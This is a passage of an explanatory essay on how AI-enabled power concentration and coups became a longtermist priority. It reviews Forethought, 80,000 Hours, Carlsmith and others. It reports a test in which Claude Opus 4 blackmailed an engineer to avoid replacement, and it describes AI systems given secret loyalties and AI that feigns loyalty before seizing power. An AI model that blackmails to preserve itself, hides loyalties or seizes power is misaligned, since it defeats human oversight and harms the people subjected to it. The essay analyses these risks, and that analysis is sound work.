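# How AI-enabled power concentration became a longtermist priority

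## What is AI-enabled power concentration, and why would longtermists care?

AI-enabled power concentration occurs when artificial intelligence lets a small group of people gain vast, unchecked power over everyone else. In this scenario the AI obeys people, whereas the older danger, which people who study advanced AI have discussed most, is that AI systems escape human control and pursue their own goals.

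*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical case in which AI systems help concentrate power in one person without malfunctioning. A popular president announces that AI systems will take over work throughout the executive branch, and demands that they put presidential directives first and run only minimal checks on legality. The press protests and officials resign, but the president replaces human staff anyway, and the courts, under pressure, allow it. An engineer who inspected the systems afterwards would find nothing wrong with them, because they work exactly as the president intended.

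Rulers have always depended on people who can refuse to cooperate, such as soldiers who won't fire or civil servants who deliberately misplace a file. Forethought argues that AI able to replace such people would remove this limit on rulers' power, so someone who wanted to take or keep power would no longer have to win supporters.

### Longtermism and the choice of problems

Many of the people who turned this worry into a priority were longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Most longtermist organisations grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Effective altruists use the term "cause area" for a problem they choose to devote money and careers to.

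Longtermists put a good deal of effort into choosing which problems to work on. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts with a reader deciding between health in developing countries, solar energy research and criminal justice reform in the United States. It argues that this choice may affect how much good a career does more than any other choice. The usual criteria are scale, neglectedness and solvability. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, describes scale as how much better the world would be without the problem. Because neglectedness counts, a problem that few people work on can outrank a larger one that already has many people working on it.

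80,000 Hours applies the tests in articles called problem profiles. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, first published its profile on this subject, *Extreme power concentration*, in April 2025 and updated it that December. The profile rates the potential scale as very large and counts a few dozen people working on the problem at a handful of organisations. It has little evidence about solvability, because so few people have tried to reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours still places the problem among the most pressing in the world, so the ranking depends heavily on scale and neglectedness. The organisation also labels the profile "exploratory" and advises most readers to bear the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, since clumsy efforts could backfire.

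### Aligned with whom?

The case of the president depends on an ambiguity in what it means for an AI system to be "aligned". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an intent-aligned AI as one that "is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition covers only the AI's motive. In one of Christiano's examples, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has made a mistake but still counts as aligned, because it was trying to do what the person wanted. By the same standard, an assistant that helps its user rig an election is aligned if that is what the user wants.

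So it matters a great deal who "you" is. Researchers use the word "principal" for the person or group whose instructions or interests an AI system serves. Commercial systems usually have several. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic lists itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users as principals, and discusses how Claude should weigh them. An AI system could also have just one. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, uses "singular loyalty" for a model that puts one person or small group above morality, law and every other allegiance. Such a model might obey the law for years, as long as doing so helped its principal.

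An intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI, would increase the risk of power concentration. In a fictional scenario in 80,000 Hours' profile, a company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that does AI research as well as human scientists. That system helps build a better one, which helps build a better one still. Rivals begin their own explosions within months, but Apex has already used its early lead to gain a strong position inside the government's AI programme. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that in reality the process might stall or laggards might catch up. If neither happened, the few people the leading systems served could have far more capable help than anyone who wanted to stop them.

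### What counts as extreme

80,000 Hours calls power concentration "extreme" only when a small number of people have the power to make all the important decisions about the future. No institution has that much power today, including the world's most powerful government. A group that used AI to seize a single state would have taken a large step towards extreme concentration, but might still be far from it.

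*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a 2026 framework by Stead and Hobbs, starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that an actor can carry out its own will despite resistance. It then sets three conditions for extreme concentration: AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

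The conditions help sort cases. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. That is relevant to the acquisition of power, but does not by itself show that the companies have disempowered anyone. A junta that used AI to take over a country but fell five years later would not meet the entrenchment condition.

The definitions differ on how few people must hold the power. 80,000 Hours gives no number. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a forecast by a pseudonymous author, sets the threshold at fewer than 25 people. A number makes a forecast much easier to interpret, but this one excludes a ruling class of several hundred families, and some researchers worry about groups of that size too. For Stead and Hobbs, an "actor" can also be a whole company or country, so a country whose economy far outgrew the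 rest of the world's might meet their definition even if its citizens still shared power. 80,000 Hours would consider that an intermediate stage, and the last stage would come when a handful of people gained control of the dominant country.

The definitions also differ over what the group must control. If two hostile blocs were each ruled by a tiny clique with an AI army, most people alive would have lost any say. That arguably satisfies Stead and Hobbs's definition, yet neither clique would make all the important decisions. Longview Philanthropy refers to control over the lives of everyone else, which could cover the two cliques or exclude them.

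The definitions differ on duration. Stead and Hobbs require permanence, or something close to it. Longview requires "durable" control and has in mind a regime that could last for many generations. 80,000 Hours leaves duration out of its definition and argues separately that extreme concentration would be hard to undo. Someone who doubts that AI could make a regime permanent can therefore accept the 80,000 Hours definition and say that the harm would be smaller than feared, but under the Stead and Hobbs definition they have to say that AI-enabled power concentration is itself unlikely.

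None of these definitions requires parliaments, courts or elections to disappear. 80,000 Hours describes how elections might continue while events moved too fast for them to have much influence. In the Apex story, a council of officials and executives still meets and takes the formal decisions by 2035, but the companies' AI systems draft most of the proposals and filter what the other members learn. The executives could seize the council outright but don't need to. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, said that such stories can "begin to feel a bit sci-fi" and asked whether checks and balances would prevent them. In the story, the checks still exist formally but have little effect. This kind of concentration is therefore harder to recognise than a coup, because there may be no identifiable day on which it happened.

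### Takeover, disempowerment and inequality

The most closely related idea is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for their own goals, against human wishes. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report with two others, has compared takeover with the AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group seizes state power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. He breaks each into a chain of three steps.

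| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The two chains differ only in whom the AI serves. In both, a superhuman system seizes power, so many of the same defences apply. For example, auditing a model for hidden goals could expose one that arose by accident in training or one that an executive planted.

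Perfect intent alignment would prevent an AI takeover but not an AI-enabled coup. It might even make a coup more likely, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, people who want power will hesitate to use an AI that could turn on them. The two risks also require different kinds of evidence. Assessing whether a model is misaligned mainly means studying the model, while assessing whether a small group controls it also means studying companies, armies and law.

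A single event might involve both human and AI power concentration. Forethought describes a plotter who stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup succeeds for a while, then the systems take power for themselves. 80,000 Hours accepts that there is no clean line between the two and that many scenarios would contain some of both. It treats them separately mainly because some dynamics are specific to human actors.

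Gradual disempowerment is a slower process that nobody has to plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the term for an incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in each. It argues that these systems have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. This loss of influence could also concentrate power, by leaving a few owners of AI in charge of nearly everyone else. But it could disempower those owners too, and power might then be spread among many AI systems rather than concentrated. Under 80,000 Hours' definition of extreme power concentration, some humans always remain in power, and they may have gained it suddenly and deliberately.

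Today's inequality is a separate issue, though people often think of it first when they hear "power concentration". 80,000 Hours notes that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, that almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion. The last figure is out of date, since Isackson (2026), in *A Trillion Reasons Democracy Is Doomed*, counted Elon Musk alone as a trillionaire in June 2026. But 80,000 Hours also notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and that the revenue of Walmart, the largest company by revenue, equals about 0.6% of world output. Even a trillionaire has rivals and depends on workers and officials who can refuse. Longtermists who work on this problem fear a world in which that is no longer true. Longview Philanthropy tells applicants to focus on that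 prospect and treats existing inequality as an adjacent issue. Present inequality still matters to the argument, because whoever is rich or powerful when advanced AI arrives will be better placed to control it.

### Why it matters to longtermists

People who aren't longtermists can also object to such a concentration of power, and 80,000 Hours gives a fair bit of weight to the common-sense view that a handful of people should not control the future. Longtermists have the further worry that a bad regime might never end. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and then a Vietnamese invasion drove them from power. Longview Philanthropy notes that authoritarian rule can also end when leaders grow old and die or when citizens rebel. A regime that people can overthrow does harm for decades, but if AI made one that nobody could overthrow, it might ruin most of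 the future. For a longtermist, that possibility can outweigh the harm from a temporary tyranny even when it is unlikely. A one per cent chance of losing a million good years is an expected loss of ten thousand years, a hundred times the length of a century of tyranny that is certain to end. The argument assumes that AI really could make a regime permanent and that the future would otherwise have gone well, and people can dispute both premises. It applies even if the rulers are not cruel, and 80,000 Hours asks its readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

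## What did longtermists think about concentrated power in 2022?

Well before 2022, longtermists counted permanent tyranny among possible future disasters. They gave it much less attention than AI systems that escape human control, and rarely described how AI would put a tyrant in power.

### Tyranny as an existential catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described three ways humanity could lose its long-term potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia". In the third, civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

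Ord then divided dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the outcome but nobody can escape it alone, as when everyone depletes a shared resource because everyone else is doing so. In a desired dystopia, most people are content with a world that has lost most of its value. In an enforced dystopia, such as a totalitarian state, a few people impose the arrangement on the rest.

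80,000 Hours' undated profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism* includes Ord's discussion of enforced dystopia at length. The profile seems to predate the article on the same subject that the organisation announced in *Why Orwell would hate AI* (August 2024). Ord thought Hitler and Stalin had shown that a regime could become an imperial superpower while keeping extreme control over its citizens. He was less sure that they wanted to control the whole world, or had the means to make a regime last. AI might supply those means by monitoring everything people do in public, on the street and online. Ord also pointed out that the internet and encrypted messages help rebels, and saw only a "credible chance" that technology would favour the rulers.

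By Ord's definition, a dystopia is an existential catastrophe if humanity loses almost all its chance of a good future when the dystopia begins, even if it doesn't last for millions of years. If humanity still has that chance when the regime falls, the period counts only as a dark age.

In these passages AI mainly helps a regime watch its subjects. Forethought later made a different argument, that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance came a little closer to that argument. Dafoe listed "robust totalitarianism" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI, and named autonomous weapons among its causes, along with lie detection, social manipulation and ubiquitous sensors. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Dafoe warned that power could shift "away from publics, towards elites and especially leaders".

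### Malevolent leaders

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) started from the character of the people who might run such a regime. They used four overlapping traits that psychologists call the "dark tetrad". Machiavellian people manipulate others and are indifferent to morality. Narcissists overestimate their own importance and crave admiration, psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, and sadists enjoy causing pain. People have these traits to different degrees, and Althaus and Baumann used "malevolent" only for those with very high levels of at least some of them. Their main examples were Hitler, Mao and Stalin.

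They gave several reasons why malevolent people reach power. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people are often obsessed with power and fame, so they try harder to get them. Their traits may also help them succeed, especially where the rule of law has broken down and a politician who won't betray or murder a rival is at a disadvantage. Other people are also bad at recognizing the danger. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Psychologists may also be missing the most dangerous people, since malevolent people with good self-control stay out of prison and have no reason to see a therapist.

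Advanced technology would make such a leader more dangerous. Malevolent people tend to take more risks, so one who ran an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and release a misaligned system. They are also more willing to make threats, which could turn a dispute between powerful actors into a catastrophe. As a worst case, Althaus and Baumann imagined Hitler or Stalin with aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and with the ability to upload minds to computers. Such a dictator might never die, and nobody would be left to restrain a sadist. So by 2020 longtermists had already published the idea that aligned AI could help cause an existential catastrophe.

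Althaus and Baumann admitted that the evidence connecting leaders' personalities to many of these dangers was fairly weak. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, which would exaggerate the link. Althaus and Baumann also thought extremist ideologies had plausibly mattered much more than anyone's personality. They focused on personality anyway, partly because tens of millions of people were already fighting those ideologies or working for political stability and the rule of law, and had probably found many of the best opportunities.

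Their focus on malevolent traits shaped the remedies they proposed. They wanted psychologists to develop tests for these traits that a clever liar couldn't cheat, which could help to screen heads of government and chief executives. They also discussed genetic selection against the traits, with many warnings. These measures might keep a sadist out of office, but they would do little about an ordinary ambitious executive who no longer needed supporters because of AI. The executives in the Apex story, for example, don't have to be malevolent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors*, another undated profile, rated the problem "sometimes recommended", which is below the organisation's top priorities.

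### The main texts of 2022

In August 2022, 80,000 Hours published Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), its longest problem profile yet, and gave the subject its highest rating. Hilton guessed that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, but accepted that the right figure might be as low as 0.5% or well over 50%.

Most of the profile concerns AI systems that seek power for themselves. In the audio version, the section on this threat runs for about 56 minutes. The part about AI empowering totalitarian governments takes about 80 seconds, more than half of which is a footnote. This part comes in a later section on dangers that would remain even if people found a way to avoid power-seeking AI. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, by a reader of the profile, similarly has several paragraphs on power-seeking AI and, apart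 from a mention in the introduction, one sentence on totalitarian regimes.

Hilton did warn in the profile that even if people managed to align AI, "we might still end up choosing something bad for it to do". Hilton therefore thought people should worry about the incentives of the humans using AI as well as those of the systems.

The most detailed argument about power-seeking AI came from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith first put the risk at about 5% by 2070, and raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. The estimate depends on six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

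1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion worth.
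5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

The word "unintended" limits what the argument covers. In Forethought's case of the president, the AI systems do what their designers intended, so the case doesn't satisfy the third and fourth premises, and the 10% figure doesn't include it.

Carlsmith was aware of the omission. He granted in the report that "the intentions of designers might not be good", but treated this as part of a wider challenge that was mostly outside its scope. His list of people whom a misaligned AI might support to gain influence includes dictators, but the AI would be using them for its own purposes rather than serving theirs.

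Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone paid much more attention to power held by humans in their 2022 survey of AI's possible long-term impacts. Power and inequality was one of the five areas they covered, along with science, cooperation and conflict, how societies form beliefs, and the values that steer the future. They discussed misalignment in the values area, so neither danger dominated the survey.

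Clarke and Whittlestone described how AI might help a small group subjugate everyone else for a long time. This could happen suddenly, as when Spanish conquistadors took over much of the Americas partly through better technology and strategy. It could also happen gradually, if automation pushed workers' share of income close to zero and left the owners of capital and AI systems in control. The group might then keep power through surveillance and manipulation, or build its values into AI systems that could pursue the same goals for longer than any person could. The survey found little analysis of where this would lead in the long run. The policies it mentioned, such as a commitment by AI companies to share extreme profits, had more to do with distributing wealth than with stopping anyone from seizing a state.

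William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, also from August 2022, introduced longtermism to a wide audience. It has a chapter on value lock-in, in which one set of values prevails and then lasts for an extremely long time. MacAskill argued that AGI could make this possible because software can be copied indefinitely and doesn't age as a ruler does. The chapter considers lock-in of both the values of a human regime and those of AI systems that had taken over. MacAskill had already raised this worry in a January 2020 interview, which Althaus and Baumann quote, saying that even if AI didn't take over the world, "it still could be some individual". In the interview, he also leaned towards the view that the rise of fascism and Stalinism was a bigger deal than the invention of nuclear weapons.

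One of longtermism's founders took human tyranny very seriously. It received relatively less weight in Carlsmith's risk estimate and in 80,000 Hours' career advice, and the career advice probably had the more direct effect on what people chose to work on.

### Why misalignment came first

Longtermists thought that an AI takeover was more likely than a permanent tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan had put the risk of perpetual totalitarianism at 5% over the next thousand years, and 80,000 Hours thought even this was much too high, since most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would still end eventually. If the risk were spread evenly, Caplan's 5% would be about 0.5% per century, a twentieth of Hilton's 10%. The comparison is rough because AI might concentrate the danger in this century, Hilton's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, and all these numbers are largely guesses.

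In 2024, 80,000 Hours still ranked the problem below its top priorities. *Stable totalitarianism* gives as the reason that the path to such a regime "involves multiple unlikely steps", because the regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. But Carlsmith's path to an AI takeover has six steps, and we can't tell which danger is greater by counting steps. That depends on how likely each step is, and in particular on whether AI would make the steps towards tyranny much easier than in the past.

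Whether concentrated power counted as a neglected problem depended on how broadly it was defined. Althaus and Baumann counted tens of millions of people who defended political stability and the rule of law or opposed dangerous ideologies, so the broad problem of defending free societies was crowded. By comparison, Hilton counted around 300 people working directly on AI-related catastrophe, and about $50 million of spending on the worst risks in 2020, against billions spent on making AI more capable. But 80,000 Hours knew of nobody who worked full-time on stable totalitarianism, which made the narrower problem of stopping AI from making a tyranny permanent more neglected than misalignment.

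Another argument was that alignment had to come first. If nobody can make an AI system do what its designers intend, neither good people nor a dictator can use it safely. Carlsmith called such a failure "a substantial barrier to good outcomes from AI more generally". Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thought the focus should be on cases where many people delegate to many AI systems. Carlsmith disagreed in a footnote. He expected to feel "substantially better" about the situation if people could align AI with a given designer or group of designers, but did not argue the point there.

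People need to be able to steer very capable AI before they can use it well, but this doesn't show that they should postpone work on misuse. Progress on alignment also helps would-be dictators. In an intelligence explosion, there might be only months between the first reliably obedient superhuman system and its use by whoever controls it, which is very little time to write laws or change how a government buys software. Some misuse is also possible before alignment is solved. The surveillance that worried Ord requires systems that recognise faces and read messages, and a government can use those before anyone knows how to control a superhuman planner.

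Who controls an AI project also affects whether it produces aligned AI in the first place, if Althaus and Baumann were right that reckless leaders are more likely to release misaligned systems. Some longtermists had a further reason not to treat concentrated power simply as a threat, because they saw possible benefits in what Nick Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

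### What was missing

None of these works explained step by step how a small group would use a lead in AI to take control of a state. Althaus and Baumann wrote only that malevolent people "might manage to obtain control of Earth". Clarke and Whittlestone discussed the conquistadors and the falling income of workers, but did not explain which orders an AI system would have to follow, who would give them, or why courts and armies would fail to stop a takeover. This made it hard to say what a defence would consist of, or to estimate how likely a takeover was.

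This affected the career advice. 80,000 Hours said it would be excited to see people work on AI-enabled totalitarianism, but wrote, "We're not sure exactly what this kind of work would look like". It suggested testing Caplan's argument or finding ways to make surveillance more compatible with privacy. Hilton's readers, by contrast, could choose between technical research, strategy and policy. About two-thirds of the people already in the field had chosen technical research. No funding call was devoted to AI-enabled power concentration either, so someone who wanted to work on the problem after reading MacAskill or Althaus and Baumann would have had to devise a project and persuade a funder that it fit under another heading.

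## How did it become a named priority between 2023 and 2025?

In early 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, published *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, a list of issues that advanced AI might raise for the long-run future. Until then he had written mostly about misaligned AI. The list adds five other subjects, including the first uses of AI, the rights of digital minds, and what he called power imbalances.

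Karnofsky argued that if AI could do hundreds of years' worth of science in a few months, a country that built it a few months before its rivals might have technology centuries ahead of theirs. He compared this to the period when a few small European states took over much of the world. He saw two ways to respond. Countries could agree in advance to share resources and territory, though he had seen little work on what such a deal would look like or whether anyone could enforce it. Or people could help a particular country or coalition build such AI first.

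He thought it was enormously important who led, but misalignment stayed his top priority, and he feared that concern about who led was "generally overrated compared to misaligned AI". His reasoning was that people like helping the good guys beat the bad guys and tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. He also worried that urging American policymakers to win a race would produce a careless national project and provoke other governments into starting their own.

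Karnofsky mainly asked which country or company should win, and gave much less attention to how to stop any winner from becoming so powerful. Rule by one person came up mostly in an appendix about whether life will keep improving, where he deliberately ignored the special role of AI. He called such rule a "live risk" and left open whether the ruler would be generous or "crazy or horrible".

### What alignment would leave unsolved

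Other writers argued more directly that alignment alone would not solve this problem. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* cites the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who argued in 2023 that even perfect alignment techniques would not be enough to make AI good for the world.

*Alignment is not all you need*, written around the start of 2025 by a staff member at the training organisation BlueDot Impact, takes this further. The author imagines that people have fixed AI's malfunctions, stopped terrorists from misusing it, solved alignment, and even persuaded every country to deploy only intent-aligned systems. Whoever controls AI that outperforms people at most work would still control most of what the world can produce, and could turn that into military, economic and political dominance. The author calls this "AI-enabled oligarchy". Regulators would struggle to enforce rules against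 a group with far better technology. Publishing the models for anyone to use might not help much either, since whoever owned the most computing power could still dominate, and terrorists would get the models too.

One reader of the essay replied with a dilemma. If the winner of the AI race will act in humanity's interests, we shouldn't want the winner to share AI with people who might not. If the winner won't, nobody will be able to force them to share. The author agreed that it would be too late to force the winner by then, but thought people could still affect who wins. Both assumed that somebody would win outright. The dilemma is much weaker if people can prevent an outright win, which is the aim of much of the later work on power concentration.

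The BlueDot author claimed only to have written these ideas down succinctly, not to have discovered them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discussed them much more fully in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published on 11 March by Forethought, the research group MacAskill had established in Oxford. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against the "all or nothing" view, on which humanity either fails to align AI and loses control forever, or succeeds and then uses AI to solve all its other problems.

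MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the number of AI systems the world could run, at a given level of ability, was growing about 25-fold a year, because the available computing power was growing 2.5-fold and each system needed only a tenth as much of it as the year before. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If these trends continue until AI can do researchers' work, they argue, the world will probably see a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human brains and institutions would not speed up to match. To illustrate the pressure, they calculated that at ten times the real pace the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

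The paper lists "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" directly after AI takeover among the challenges of such a decade. It also argues against the claim, common in 2022, that alignment had to come first, because some challenges will arrive before anyone has an aligned superintelligence to help with them, and some solutions only work if people start early. One example is an agreement to share power after AGI arrives. Rivals have a reason to sign while each of them might lose the race, but the winner would have little reason to. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore proposed spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries now, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

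They also wanted to make it more likely that responsible people run AI companies and governments, which is close to Karnofsky's hope for "good decision-makers". But this was now one of several measures, and preventing extreme concentration came first on their list.

A reader who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion can discount much of this worry. In its 2026 career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours reports that experts give the argument for an explosion a 40–60% chance of being broadly correct, and concedes that financial markets and mainstream forecasts still imply ordinary economic growth. But parts of the worry would apply even if AI progressed more slowly. A president who replaced officials with obedient AI over twenty years would still have removed people who could refuse an order.

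### The career advice changes

80,000 Hours published a short article, *AI-enabled power grabs*, in April 2025. The article draws largely on Forethought's report on coups and describes three routes to power. People inside an AI company might give its systems secret loyalties to one person or a small group, while the systems appear to serve the public. A military leader might make an army's AI obey only him. Or a political leader, elected or not, might use AI for surveillance and policing to defeat any opposition.

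80,000 Hours moved AI-enabled power concentration near the top of its public ranking on 26 June and explained the change in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). It had ranked AI first since 2016, but its main article on AI had mostly been about AI systems with their own goals. The new entry overlapped with an older one on stable totalitarianism, but 80,000 Hours wanted to focus on the scenarios it considered most severe and urgent. It also worried about small groups gaining dangerous amounts of control even where the result wasn't totalitarian in the usual sense.

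In the announcement, 80,000 Hours thought that because so few people worked on power grabs, it might be even more important for people to consider this problem than AI takeover. But it also thought the problem might prove less pressing once more people had looked into it, or add little danger if the other problems on the list were solved.

Rose Hadshar's long profile then replaced the short article. 80,000 Hours calls it an update, but it is really a new article. The organisation lists it under October 2025 in its archive but gives December in the audio version, which was released on 12 December.

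| | April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *AI-enabled power grabs* | *Extreme power concentration* |
| Scope | A person or small group uses AI to take control of economies, armies and governments | A few people come to make all the important decisions, whether or not they seize power |
| Rating | None in the article; near the top of the list from June | "Highest priority" |
| Objections | No separate discussion | Five, each with replies |
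| Advice | Calls for more work on safeguards | Most people should bear the risk in mind; a few should work on it directly |

The change of scope matters more than the change of title, because the long profile covers power concentration that happens without a power grab in the ordinary sense. For example, if a company replaced most of its staff with AI and legally grew richer than the rest of the world combined, a handful of executives might be able to ignore every government. The profile also covers the possibility that people can no longer understand what is happening and so can't organise to stop it. Hadshar also had a tactical reason for the milder wording. In the profile, 80,000 Hours calls "power grabs" a "spicier" phrase than "power concentration" and recommends less adversarial language.

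"Highest priority" is 80,000 Hours' judgement about the problem, while "exploratory" describes how deeply it has studied it. Its advice that most readers shouldn't work on the problem yet makes sense because the field was so small, with few jobs to apply for and no project to which 80,000 Hours could confidently send large numbers of people. For someone well placed to help, it said this was "pretty likely" to be the best option. Everyone else could still be useful in an existing job. Someone at an AI company, for example, might notice that a new policy would give one executive too much control.

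Hadshar was also worried about doing harm. A detailed account of how to seize power might give ambitious people ideas. If everyone believed that everyone else was plotting, some might try to act first. A measure against one group can also help another. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies can make it easier for officials to seize power. These are good reasons to be cautious about publishing detailed plots, but weaker reasons to oppose auditing models or protecting whistleblowers, which would be much harder to misuse.

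Hadshar announced the long version in *New 80k problem profile* (2025), where she called the article a "waymarker", an interim overview of a subject without a consensus. Researchers disagreed about whether to fear a chief executive or a head of state, and about whether deliberate plots or economic incentives were the bigger danger. Her own main reasons for thinking concentrated power bad were common sense and a dislike of a universe with a single dominant actor, which she admitted was "very woolly".

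In a comment on the profile, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) wrote that the risk seemed at least as great as that of AI takeover and hoped to see ten times as many people usefully working on it by 2027. Another commenter complained that the profile had ignored the option of banning superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that power might become dangerously concentrated without superintelligence, so a ban might have to cover less capable systems and come quite soon.

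On 22 January 2026, Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduced the 80,000 Hours ranking, which placed extreme power concentration second, between power-seeking AI and engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours called the three "nearly tied" in its 2026 guide, and in July 2026 it listed them in the same order among its core problems. It put gradual disempowerment in a separate group of emerging priorities. This division is a little awkward, because the long profile on power concentration includes some of the same economic forces.

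### Why it rose when it did

Shorter timelines are the best-documented explanation. In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping the transition to AGI go well. When it changed its list of problems that June, it gave this new strategy and the possibility of AGI by 2030 as reasons. In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours notes that the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus had fallen from 50 years until AGI in 2020 to five. Shorter timelines can explain why 80,000 Hours wrote more about AI. But because they make every danger from AI more urgent, they can't explain why AI-enabled power concentration rose to second place while gradual disempowerment and the moral status of digital minds stayed among the emerging problems.

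Neglectedness helps to explain that, and 80,000 Hours cited it explicitly. The 2026 guide cites an estimate of about 1,100 AI safety researchers, against "only tens of people" working directly on power concentration. Suppose that two problems are equally large and equally solvable, and that each doubling of the workforce does the same amount of good. If one has 1,100 people and the other has 50, an extra person achieves 22 times as much on the second. This is why a problem that 80,000 Hours understood much less well could come close to a tie with AI takeover. The weak point is solvability, since an extra person achieves very little if nobody knows what would help. (It also means that power concentration could fall in the ranking as the field grows, even if the danger stays the same.)

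The arguments had also improved, at least by becoming more specific. By April 2025, 80,000 Hours could draw on Forethought's report, which supplied much of the detail missing in 2022. In June, 80,000 Hours told readers that it had changed the framing to focus on particular scenarios. This is good evidence that the new arguments affected the ranking, but not that they are correct. A detailed scenario shows people what to guard against, but it can also make an unlikely event seem more likely than it is.

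Many of those arguments came from a small group of people. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and later established Forethought. Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, co-wrote the report behind the short article and then wrote the long one. Forethought also runs the form that readers of the profile can use to offer help. These ties are public, and 80,000 Hours would naturally ask one of the few people who had studied the problem to write about it. But we shouldn't count agreement between Forethought and 80,000 Hours as two independent judgements. People outside the group also contributed. Hadshar thanked Karnofsky and several researchers outside Forethought for comments and disagreement, and the work on gradual disempowerment came from elsewhere. It is hard to know whether the problem would have become as high a priority without Forethought, though I would be surprised if it had happened as quickly.

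The other explanations are more speculative. One is that AI models followed instructions fairly well, so people worried less about AI rebelling and more about it obeying. This is psychologically plausible, and one commenter on the BlueDot essay argued that AGI that follows instructions is easier to build, and so more likely, than AGI with good values of its own. But 80,000 Hours did not give this as a reason. It kept loss of control at the top of its list, and its 2026 guide has far more on that danger than on power concentration. The guide describes a test in which Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, blackmailed an engineer over an apparent affair in 90% of cases to avoid being replaced, which suggests that 80,000 Hours did not consider alignment nearly solved.

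Another is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the company's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within a week Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the formal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out. The BlueDot essay connects this to concentrated power only in a footnote, which cites Altman's earlier assurance that the board could fire him and wrongly says he returned after two weeks. The crisis may well have made some longtermists trust company boards less. But it is a poor example of the mechanism that Forethought fears, because Altman won with the support of hundreds of employees, which a chief executive whose staff were mostly AI systems would not need.

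Politics is the explanation with the least written evidence, although the timing fits. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and soon began removing large numbers of federal officials, a few months before 80,000 Hours wrote about political leaders using AI to entrench themselves. But 80,000 Hours named neither OpenAI nor any political event when it explained its new ranking, and its long profile says the scenario isn't about particular real people or companies. MacAskill had also raised the worry in 2020, before these events. Still, an organisation that wants to advise people of all parties has an obvious reason not to name a sitting president, so its silence doesn't rule out the influence of politics.

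## How could a small group use AI to seize a state?

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar tried to supply the steps that the work of 2022 had left out. The report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The report described this as far beyond the systems of the day, but said that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

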